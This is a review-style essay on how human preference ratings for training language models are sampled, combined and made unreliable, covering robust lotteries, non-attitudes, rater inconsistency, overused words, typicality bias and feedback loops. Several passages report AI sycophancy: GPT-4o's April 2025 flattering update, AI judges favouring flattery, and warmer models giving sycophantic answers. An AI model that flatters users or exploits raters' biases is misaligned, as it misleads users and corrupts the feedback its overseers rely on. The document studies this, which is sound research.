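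This is decent evidence that people in different countries share some broad expectations. But agreement could average 80% even if the same people were in the minority every time, and OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared, leaving their disagreements for later work. The company also chose the prompts and required participants to read English. GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Part of the 80% may therefore be agreement between new raters and a model that earlier raters had shaped.

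### Choosing models when groups want opposite things

Better samples and more varied answers can reveal that groups disagree, but someone still has to decide how to handle the disagreement. A Bradley-Terry ranking puts every model on one scale, so it can't represent a group that prefers model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the maximal lottery, an older voting rule that can represent such preferences. It gives each model a probability of selection, chosen so that no rival would beat the selected model more than half the time on average.

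Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the rule with English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users, where each group splits 80–20 on every pair of models. Most English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers have the circular preferences just described. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 wins a pooled majority against each rival, so the lottery always selects it. At 49%, the pooled majority for model 1 over model 3 reverses, and the rule gives a completely different result.

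| Rule | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest win rate in either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery, 51% English speakers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Maximal lottery, 49% English speakers | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | 35% |
| Robust lottery, any shares | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 40% |

Changing the mix of voters by two percentage points takes model 3 from never being selected to being selected half the time. When the lottery always selects model 1, the lowest win rate is only 20%, because 80% of the time Spanish speakers would prefer model 3.

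Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which protects whichever group does worst. In its strictest form, it chooses the probabilities $p_i$ to maximise

$$\min_{k,\,j} \sum_i p_i \, P_k(i \text{ beats } j)$$

where $k$ is a group, $j$ is a rival model, and $P_k$ is the win rate in that group. A model's win rate against itself counts as 50%. In the example, this means selecting model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third of the time. Each group then gets at least a 40% win rate against any single rival, however many people belong to it. Milder versions guard only against limited changes in the groups' shares.

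The researchers also tried the method on real votes. On LMArena, the ordinary lottery always selected Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the strictest robust version spread its probability over that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On LMArena votes grouped by language and HUMAINE votes grouped by ethnicity, robust lotteries raised the lowest group's win rate and modestly lowered it for the groups that had been doing best. For the five pairs of LMArena models with the most disagreement, two voters from different language groups would belong to groups whose majorities preferred opposite models 42–47% of the time. The figure for a typical pair must be lower. A model may also lose in Polish because it writes bad Polish, which would not mean that Polish speakers value different things.

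Someone also has to choose which groups the lottery protects. A lottery that protects language groups may do nothing for religious minorities within them, and the strictest form lets a very small group change the outcome for everyone. The robust lottery is a reasonable way to share out models among people who disagree, but it doesn't reveal a preference they all share.

### What reweighting can't correct

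Post-stratification works only if the people sampled from each group answer like the rest of that group. Online panels may fail this condition because their members have signed up to do paid tasks on a computer. Dai (2026) points out in *Who is the public?* that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that it is hard to know how this affects who takes part. A representative sample may give the results authority as well as accuracy, but a panel that only looks representative might not provide either.

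Panel members could differ from other people of the same age in their experience with chatbots. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of public attitudes, found that regular users of language models scored nearly 19 points higher on a scale of how favourably people viewed the models. The analysis controlled for age, gender, education and politics, so weighting a sample by those traits wouldn't remove the difference. It would be surprising if a favourable view of chatbots were unrelated to a preference for one kind of answer, though the two are not the same.

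In the earlier example, 40% of older people in the sample preferred A. Suppose two-thirds of them used chatbots, and that 50% of older users but only 20% of older non-users preferred A. If only a quarter of older people in the population use chatbots, then 27.5% of all older people prefer A. Support for A in the whole population is then about 40%, not the 49% that weighting by age gave. These numbers are invented, but no correction for age would remove this kind of error, however large the sample.

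The same panels may also supply the raters who train models. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to factual errors, recruited participants through Prolific and warns that many Prolific workers are experienced at evaluating AI and creating data for it. PRISM and HUMAINE also recruited through Prolific. If some of their participants also rate answers for developers, any agreement between the participants and developers' raters is partly between people who have done the same job and perhaps followed similar instructions. Post-stratification can't remove that overlap, because a census doesn't count how many people rate chatbots for money.

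## The view that many ratings record no settled preference

Better samples and reweighting both depend on people having preferences to report. But someone paid to compare two answers has to pick one, even if they don't care which is better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before asking whose preferences they are or how to combine them. Win rates can't show whether raters have preferences, because an arbitrary pick counts as much as a firm choice.

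### Four kinds of answer

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related to their own answers at another time. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results a lot.

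In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often work out what they prefer only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B and then give B the higher score, or respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. This may partly explain the conflicts that Bansal and colleagues found between scores and direct comparisons.

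Ghafouri and colleagues also point to faults in the measurement, and they sort ratings into four categories. Their examples come from PRISM participants who rated the same reply more than once.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Typical sign | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Ratings of the same item vary widely, and nothing in it could explain why | A reply to "Hello" rated 10, 50 and 100 |
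| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot | Ratings change with the wording or with what stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a badly designed task | Ratings make no sense for the content, or depend on the order of items | A reply that only repeated the prompt rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may be weak | Ratings hold across time and wording and predict what the person does | Agreement with a political statement rated 63 and 85, which suggests a real but unsettled view |

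Consistency is only a rough guide to these categories. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can rate consistently and still disagree with the other, because they are answering different questions. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either would also look consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that a weak preference can still be worth learning from. Most of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 is therefore unaffected by their argument, since most raters already dislike invented facts before they are asked. They are more worried about judgements of political neutrality, harm, emotional support and controversial advice.

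Random answers alone would also do limited damage. If a share $n$ of raters choose at random and the others choose A with probability $p$, A's overall win rate is

$$(1-n)p + \frac{n}{2}$$

With $p$ at 70% and $n$ at 40%, A wins 62% of the time. The majority is smaller but still favours A. Ratings without a preference behind them become a serious problem if they lean one way, for example towards whichever answer looks more polished.

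### Did the same question deserve the same rating?

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one person had given nearly identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs. In 44 of them, the prompt, reply and model were identical, and the ratings differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

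The 57% figure doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, as the researchers acknowledge, because they classified only pairs that were already inconsistent. A difference of 15 points is also fairly common. They chose it because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's ratings, and if those shifts followed a bell curve around zero, about a third would be larger.

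Participants may also have had good reason to rate identical exchanges differently. PRISM participants saw replies next to each other, so a plain greeting might reasonably score lower beside a warmer one. Someone who writes "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" may also be reacting to the earlier advice. After the opening message, PRISM showed participants two replies from the same model, so some of the 44 pairs may be identical replies shown together rather than judgements from separate occasions. This seems quite likely for a long reply about investment tips, which a model would seldom repeat word for word in another conversation.

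Ghafouri and colleagues' other test used a much smaller dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They rated requests, not model answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. For those three, people's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

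The most dramatic case is the least convincing evidence for this view. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request about raising the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown. But participants as a group also rated the two differently, at about 80 and 65 respectively. Perhaps people were responding to a real difference, because the wording about ignoring alarms sounded more like sabotage.

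A pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence. Their average ratings were 48 and 49, but 22% of people rated the two questions more than 30 points apart. Only 5% rated two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives that far apart. Many people seem to have unstable judgements about debatable requests, and inattention alone doesn't explain why their ratings of the harmless questions were so much more consistent.

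### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changes the majority judgement on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures appear too high.

On average, the less consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13.2 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

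For the majority judgements, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and checked whether most scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent raters changed the result for 17 prompts, or 11.3% of 150, and using only the less consistent raters changed it for 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure probably combines the effects of two opposite filters. It could also be 17 out of a smaller number of prompts, if the researchers left some out.

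Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, aiming for 84% of them to fall in the middle of their harm scale. When raters are almost evenly split, removing half of them for any reason will probably change some majorities. Even 11% would matter, though, if developers saw it on ordinary prompts.

The measure of inconsistency can also count careful raters as inconsistent. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Prompts on the same theme can range from harmless to alarming, so a careful person might give one a 5 and another a 90. The less consistent raters' leniency might then be a real difference of opinion that the filter removes.

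Li and colleagues interpret disagreement about harm as meaningful. In their data, people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But personal traits and their interactions explained only about 7% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same kinds of traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. They say it is still an open question whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

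### Changing answers over days and weeks

Most preference datasets don't repeat questions, so the best evidence on stability comes from studies designed to do so. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six scenarios came up twice in every 60-choice session, with the patients and their details in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

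Participants departed from their own usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured one patient. Someone choosing by coin flip would depart from their usual choice only about 34–38% of the time over six to ten repetitions, because the usual choice is whichever came up more often. So people's choices were far from random even on hard cases, but a single answer to a hard case is not very reliable.

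Instability was higher for scenarios that a person's other choices suggested they would find difficult, and for people who weighed more factors. It was also slightly higher among people who took longer to decide, which is hard to explain by carelessness. Models trained on one person's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable group. For a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was five points. Some of the failure to predict individual choices therefore comes from instability in the choices themselves.

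The most stable participants relied more and more on the factor that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or working out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but that it's impossible to tell the two apart from people's choices alone. Most raters of chatbot answers face much lower stakes, and perhaps care less about their decisions.

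Experts' ratings aren't always steadier. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in their own fields on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, each participant scored six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea on overall quality and eight specific qualities, giving 7,938 ratings in total. The human-written idea was the same both times, but nobody had told the participants it would be.

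The reliability of the overall scores for this repeated idea was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score again. An individual's score had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the researchers could confidently rule out measurement noise. But the title's claim of drift is stronger than the evidence for it. The average score rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no overall shift. The researchers also found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

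Between the two rounds, the team fitted an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to pick new ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier AI ideas. Each person also rated one idea in both rounds, and after the team subtracted the change in that score, the gain became a loss of 0.16. The team concludes that the improvement was only temporary. It may have been, but the corrected estimate's interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which easily includes a real gain of 0.29. One repeated idea per person makes the correction too noisy to settle the question.

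### What people say they value and what they reward

A rater can be consistent and still reward things they never said they wanted. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared the survey answers of 1,396 PRISM participants with their ratings of 29,347 replies. They computed twelve features from the text of each reply. Seven were meant to approximate survey attributes, such as being factual or safe. The survey hadn't asked about the other five, which included length, formatting and wording typical of refusals. They compared replies to the same prompt and adjusted for which model had written them.

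The features that nobody had asked about explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven text measures did. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher out of 100, and the same increase in lists and headings with a rating 1.9 points higher. Refusal wording and AI disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.1 points lower. Among the text measures, relevance to the prompt was associated with a 3.7-point increase, and cautionary phrases with almost no change. Length had the largest effect even though PRISM limited the length of replies.

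People who said an attribute was especially important to them also didn't have a noticeably stronger preference for responses that scored higher on the corresponding text measure. On its face, this suggests that people's stated values have little to do with their choices.

The same study also gives good reason to doubt that conclusion. Its text measures were crude. The one for "factual and informative", for example, counted numbers and capitalised words. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people who said they cared more about an attribute did give relatively higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. This held after the researchers adjusted for the models' general reputation for quality. People may know what they value without knowing which features of a text make them think it is there.

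Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this kind of link between what people say and what they do as a sign of a genuine preference.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much people differ in their taste for length. The average effect of length was 0.23 standard deviations of a person's own ratings, and this effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.17. Length would therefore hardly matter to someone one standard deviation below the average (0.06) but would strongly raise the ratings of someone one standard deviation above it (0.40). This estimate depends on a particular statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to rule out the possibility that people have no stable differences in their taste for length.

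If these differences are real, six conversations per person aren't enough to measure them. The researchers split each participant's conversations into random halves and estimated the person's tastes from each half. The average correlation between the two estimates was 0.02. When the researchers simulated people with equally few conversations and stable tastes as strong as those estimated, the correlation for length was still only 0.04. A low correlation between the halves can therefore result from having too few conversations, even when people have stable preferences.

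The study's pooled model correctly predicted which of two replies a person would rate higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better pooled model without any personal information raised it by 1.11 points. A developer with a few ratings per user would clearly gain more accuracy by improving the pooled model than by adding personal information, but this doesn't establish that people have no individual tastes.

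### Why an unsettled preference may be easier to shape

If some preferences form only when people are asked, the answers they are shown could influence those preferences. Suppose somebody has no firm view on how an assistant should present advice. After months of reading neat lists with bold headings, they may treat that format as a sign of care and choose it for that reason. Someone who has long disliked lists has a reason to resist this influence.

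The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea of how much exposure could affect choices. If exposure to a style adds 0.5 to its score, a person who would have chosen it 50% of the time chooses it 62% of the time, while someone who would have chosen it 95% of the time chooses it 97% of the time. This assumes that exposure adds the same amount for everyone, and a 50% choice rate can also come from a person who is consistently indifferent.

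None of these studies tests whether unsettled preferences are easier for models to shape, so that claim is an inference. Keswani and colleagues' participants chose between patients, not model outputs. Zhang, Wang and Chen suggest that reading AI-generated ideas may have changed the standard by which participants judged the human-written idea, but their design couldn't isolate such an effect. Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference between experienced and inexperienced users in how well stated priorities matched ratings, but that comparison doesn't directly test shaping either.

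There are also reasons to doubt the inference. People who click at random because they don't care may not notice a style, so exposure to it would not change what they prefer. If one chatbot can easily create a preference, switching to another might easily undo it. People's broader wishes also seem fairly steady, since most PRISM-X participants still endorsed what they had written about AI two years earlier.

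If models do shape preferences, checking raters for consistency wouldn't reveal it. A person who has learned from chatbots to expect lists might choose them on any day, however the question is worded. Ghafouri and colleagues' scheme would classify that preference as genuine, because its checks measure how stable a preference is, not where it came from. A developer who kept only consistent ratings could therefore keep the preferences that earlier models had shaped most strongly.

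## The view that models shape the preferences they are trained on

Suppose a developer trains a model on the choices of raters, 55% of whom prefer answers with bullet points. If the new model then uses bullet points in 95% of its answers, training has exaggerated the raters' existing preference. This is called bias amplification, and it can happen without any change in the raters. If the same raters use the model for a year and 65% of them come to prefer bullet points, the model has changed their preferences, which is called a preference shift.

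A developer can detect amplification by asking the raters again. If their preferences haven't changed, their votes will still split 55–45, and the model's 95% will look excessive. Ratings become circular only if preferences shift, because the new votes will then lean further towards bullet points and seem to confirm that the model was right.

In the strongest case for a feedback loop, raters lean slightly towards some feature, and training turns this leaning into a strong tendency in the model. Millions of people then read the model's answers and get used to the feature. Some of them rate the next model, and their slightly stronger preference goes into its training. Psychologists have long known about the mere-exposure effect, in which people often come to like things they have seen many times. The effect probably applies to chatbot style at least sometimes.

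### Words that models overuse

Soon after ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that chatbots used words like "delve" and "intricate" unusually often. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether human raters were responsible. They compared the Base version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, which was trained only to continue text, with the Instruct version, which was trained further, partly on human preferences. Both versions continued 9,853 half-finished abstracts of medical papers from 2020.

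"Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's continuations and 51.4 times in Instruct's. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used all but one of them significantly more often than the scientists who wrote the original abstracts.

The researchers then had Instruct write many versions of the same abstracts. They made 30 pairs of versions of about equal length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After the researchers removed careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

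A leaning this small could still have a large effect. RLHF with a penalty for straying from the starting model aims for

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability of writing answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi^*$ is the trained model's probability, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% win rate is a score gap of only about 0.1. But if $\beta$ is 0.05, this gap multiplies the odds of the favoured version by nearly seven.

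But the 52.4% is less certain than it looks. Juzek and Ward report that a second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, confirms the preference. That analysis appears to test whether the share differs from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. Its standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 55.5%. Because that interval includes 50%, the raters may have had no preference for these words.

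If the preference is real, the experiment can't show where it came from. Juzek and Ward note that nearly all the words that models overuse were becoming more common before language models arrived. Their participants were 30 years old on average, so they may have liked the vocabulary of their own generation. They may also have picked up some of their taste from chatbots, which were already popular when they took part. Juzek and Ward didn't vary how much model output participants had read, so their result is modest evidence for amplification and no evidence for a shift.

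Some of language models' habits may not come from raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who studied why language models so often write about a lighthouse and someone called Elias. For one open model, they traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in the data its developers had used for further training. Such a pattern could arise even if nobody preferred Elias to other names.

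### A preference for the expected

Raters may also favour the answers that sound most familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and think it helps explain why trained models give such similar answers. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time.

To measure the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. The researchers measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a model without any feedback training gave to its text. They then fitted

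$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon$$

Here $r$ is how helpful people rated the answer, $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the answer does the task, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The weight $\alpha$ is positive if people rate more typical text higher. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one model used to measure typicality and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

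Putting this reward into the RLHF formula gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

so any positive $\alpha$ makes common answers more common. Take two equally good jokes, one of which the starting model tells 60% of the time and the other 40%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2 and the familiar joke's share rises to 69%. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, the share rises to 88%. Typicality works as a tie-breaker, so it matters most in tasks like creative writing, where many answers are equally good. The measured 0.57 can't go straight into this formula, because the researchers averaged the probability over the pieces of each text, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

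This is a neat account of how a model could become much more conventional than its raters without changing them. The evidence is weaker because the paired answers were matched only on correctness. Clear writing is usually more predictable, so raters may have rewarded clarity rather than typicality. The models used to measure typicality had also probably been trained on some chatbot output, in which case their scores partly measure similarity to a chatbot. The researchers mention the mere-exposure effect as a possible cause of the bias, but they didn't test it by varying what raters had read beforehand.

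Feedback training also doesn't seem to destroy a model's variety. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* asked a model for several answers with the probability of each, and recovered about two-thirds of the diversity the model had before feedback training. Training on example answers doesn't always reduce variety either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can leave a model too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data.

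### Reward models that disagree with raters

Amplification may happen earlier, when a reward model learns from people's choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to increase one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of answers, three to a pair. The researchers compared the majority's choices with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs.

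People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, but the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. People preferred the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models scored it higher in 47.5%. Ties may explain part of the difference, because people could choose them and reward models almost never produce them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models magnify subtle patterns in raters' choices, but not all of their results fit this. Longer answers were slightly less likely to win people's votes (a correlation of −0.09), and the correlation was about the same in the reward models' training data. Yet length had a correlation of 0.67 with the reward models' choices, so the models reversed the raters' leaning instead of amplifying it. On lists, the reward models matched people closely, and on flattery they leaned less towards the flattering version than people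 did. The study is better evidence that reward models learn raters' preferences inaccurately than that they exaggerate them.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If developers replace human raters with AI judges like these, models could become more flattering without anyone having asked for it.

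The researchers reduced these errors by giving the reward models extra examples in which the padded, vague or jargon-filled answer lost. The share of pairs in which the longer version scored higher fell to 45.2%, and the equivalent share for jargon fell to about 23%. Performance on a standard test of reward models dropped by less than 1%. This worked because people's judgements were still available for comparison. The participants who judged length and jargon had all passed Prolific's test for AI work, so they were probably used to reading model output, but they still disliked padding.

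The best-known example outside a research study is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become absurdly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Early tests with users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

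This looks like amplification. People may enjoy a compliment in a single answer and still dislike an assistant that compliments everything, so a model trained on ratings of single answers can learn to compliment too much. The complaints also suggest that many users' tastes hadn't changed with the model, though they had only a few days to do so.

### Experiments that vary exposure

To show a preference shift, researchers have to change what people are exposed to and then measure their judgements. Glickman and Sharot (2025) did this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. They chose "sad" slightly more often than "happy", and an algorithm trained on their answers chose it more often still. New participants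 who saw the algorithm's answers became more likely to say "sad". This shift was larger than when people interacted with other people.

This short experiment produced a small but complete feedback loop, with both amplification and a change in people. But the participants were judging faces, and the algorithm classified images. Someone unsure whether a crowd looks sad has a good reason to consider a second opinion. It's less clear that people would treat a chatbot's formatting as evidence about which formatting they like.

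In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report two experiments in which 1,604 people read or received advice about conflicts with others. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as higher quality and were more willing to use the model again.

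The experiments changed people's opinions about a conflict. They also found that people like flattery, and a developer could easily make a model more flattering. They didn't test whether being flattered once makes people want more flattery the next time, which would have to happen for their preferences to shift.

A much longer experiment comes closer to testing this view. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a Llama model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers set the warmth by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations, so participants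 couldn't easily change its behavior through conversation. Participants talked to their version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British policy.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had gradually fallen and ratings of the cold versions had risen by about the same amount. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any point.

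So people assigned to a cold model came to like it more, as the mere-exposure effect predicts, but people assigned to a warm model got tired of it. Both trends also have a less interesting explanation. Each participant rated only one model, so they may have started judging each conversation against the previous ones, which would pull everyone's ratings towards the middle of the scale.

The results for what people wanted are stronger evidence of a shift. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm model rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Each week, they were also about 6 points sadder that their conversations had finished. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session with the model, warmth made no significant difference to their interest in companionship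 a month later. So repeated use of a certain kind of AI seems to affect how much people want that kind of AI.

This comparison can't show how much of the 5.8 points comes from warm models attracting people and how much from cold models putting them off. In automated tests, sycophancy also rose with warmth, from 37% of answers at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though these tests covered a slightly wider range of settings than participants saw.

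Kirk and colleagues suggest that such models could create self-reinforcing demand, partly because people who felt sadder about the end of their conversations also wanted more AI companionship. This is only a correlation, and loneliness might explain both. More importantly for RLHF, the outcomes after the month were ratings of one assigned model, feelings of attachment and stated intentions. These don't measure whether participants became more likely to choose a warm reply over a cold one, which is the judgement that would train the next model.

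The trial also shows how ratings could mislead developers even if people's tastes don't change. Raters usually judge a model after a brief conversation, when the advantage of warmth is close to 11 points. Users talk to the model for months, and over that time the advantage may be closer to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that it rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on first impressions could explain this trend, although companies may also have deliberately chosen friendlier personalities.

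People who worry about a feedback loop often point to the protests of August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that they had lost something like a friend, and OpenAI soon brought the old model back for paying subscribers. The episode shows that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4o changed what they wanted. The protesters were self-selected, and they may have wanted a warm companion before they ever used GPT-4o. People also complain when a company removes a product they rely on, whether or not it has changed their tastes. Nobody knows what the same users would have preferred after two years with a colder model.

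### Features that put people off

Exposure could also make people dislike things that models often do, such as writing in a human-like tone. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured this tone by using GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate how much more likely a text is to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". They applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets, including PRISM and votes from Chatbot Arena. In all five preference datasets, the preferred answers were 1% to 4% less human-like than the rejected ones.

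Some of this difference probably reflects quality, because weaker models often wrote chattier answers. In a more controlled test, the researchers trained a Llama model to sound less human-like and asked people to compare it with the original on 500 prompts. The less human-like model won 40% of the comparisons and the original won 36%, which isn't a significant difference. Some participants thought pleasantries wasted words, or that a machine shouldn't apologize. Others liked the original for being friendly.

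One result from the same study counts against a simple loop. When the researchers trained the Llama model on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs, its tone became less human-like, so raters' choices discouraged one of the model's habits. But this doesn't show that using chatbots had caused raters to dislike a human-like tone. In PRISM, people who were more familiar with language models did not differ significantly in their taste in tone from those who were less familiar.

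Some words may also lose their appeal once people recognise them as a chatbot's. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, participants preferred the version with more overused words 54.5% of the time when it didn't contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% when it did, perhaps because they noticed the word and held it against the text. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison, and it seems to rest on only about eight of the 30 pairs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They had also removed every version containing "delve" or 20 other notorious words, because readers had already turned against "delve". The overall preference rate of 52.4% therefore applies only to overused words that people hadn't yet learned to spot, and including the others might have pushed it below 50%.

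*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.17 million answers from Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora with answers that language models wrote to aim for different levels of popularity. To make an answer more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the real sites, answers with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes, while those with emotional appeal or memorable phrasing tended to get more. A formula that predicted popularity almost perfectly among the AI answers was useless for the real ones.

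This suggests that models are poor at identifying what wins votes on public forums. Yet when 100 people compared ordinary AI answers with human-written ones, they preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of the 134 pairs, though they judged it more human-sounding in only 6.7%. Forum voters may favor entertaining answers, while study participants may care more about completeness. Participants answered the questions about preference and human authorship on the same screen, so one question may have influenced the other. The study also didn't vary how much AI text they had read, so it can't show whether familiarity increases or reduces the preference.

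### Why the direction may depend on the feature

The earlier formula for a person's choice, $b + eX_i + u_i$, used a single number $e$ for the effect of exposure. The evidence on warmth and vocabulary suggests that each feature needs its own $e$, and that some may be negative. Even a single feature can have opposite effects on how much people enjoy a model and how much they want it. In the month-long trial, a warm model became less engaging, but its users became more interested in AI companionship than users of a cold model did.

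One plausible guess is that people turn against chatbot habits they can name, such as "delve" or an automatic compliment, and get used to ones they don't notice, such as the usual order of points in an answer. If so, complaints about chatbots would mostly concern features for which the feedback loop corrects itself, and the features most likely to spread would attract few complaints. The comparison of texts with and without "nuanced" fits this guess but is far too weak to establish it.

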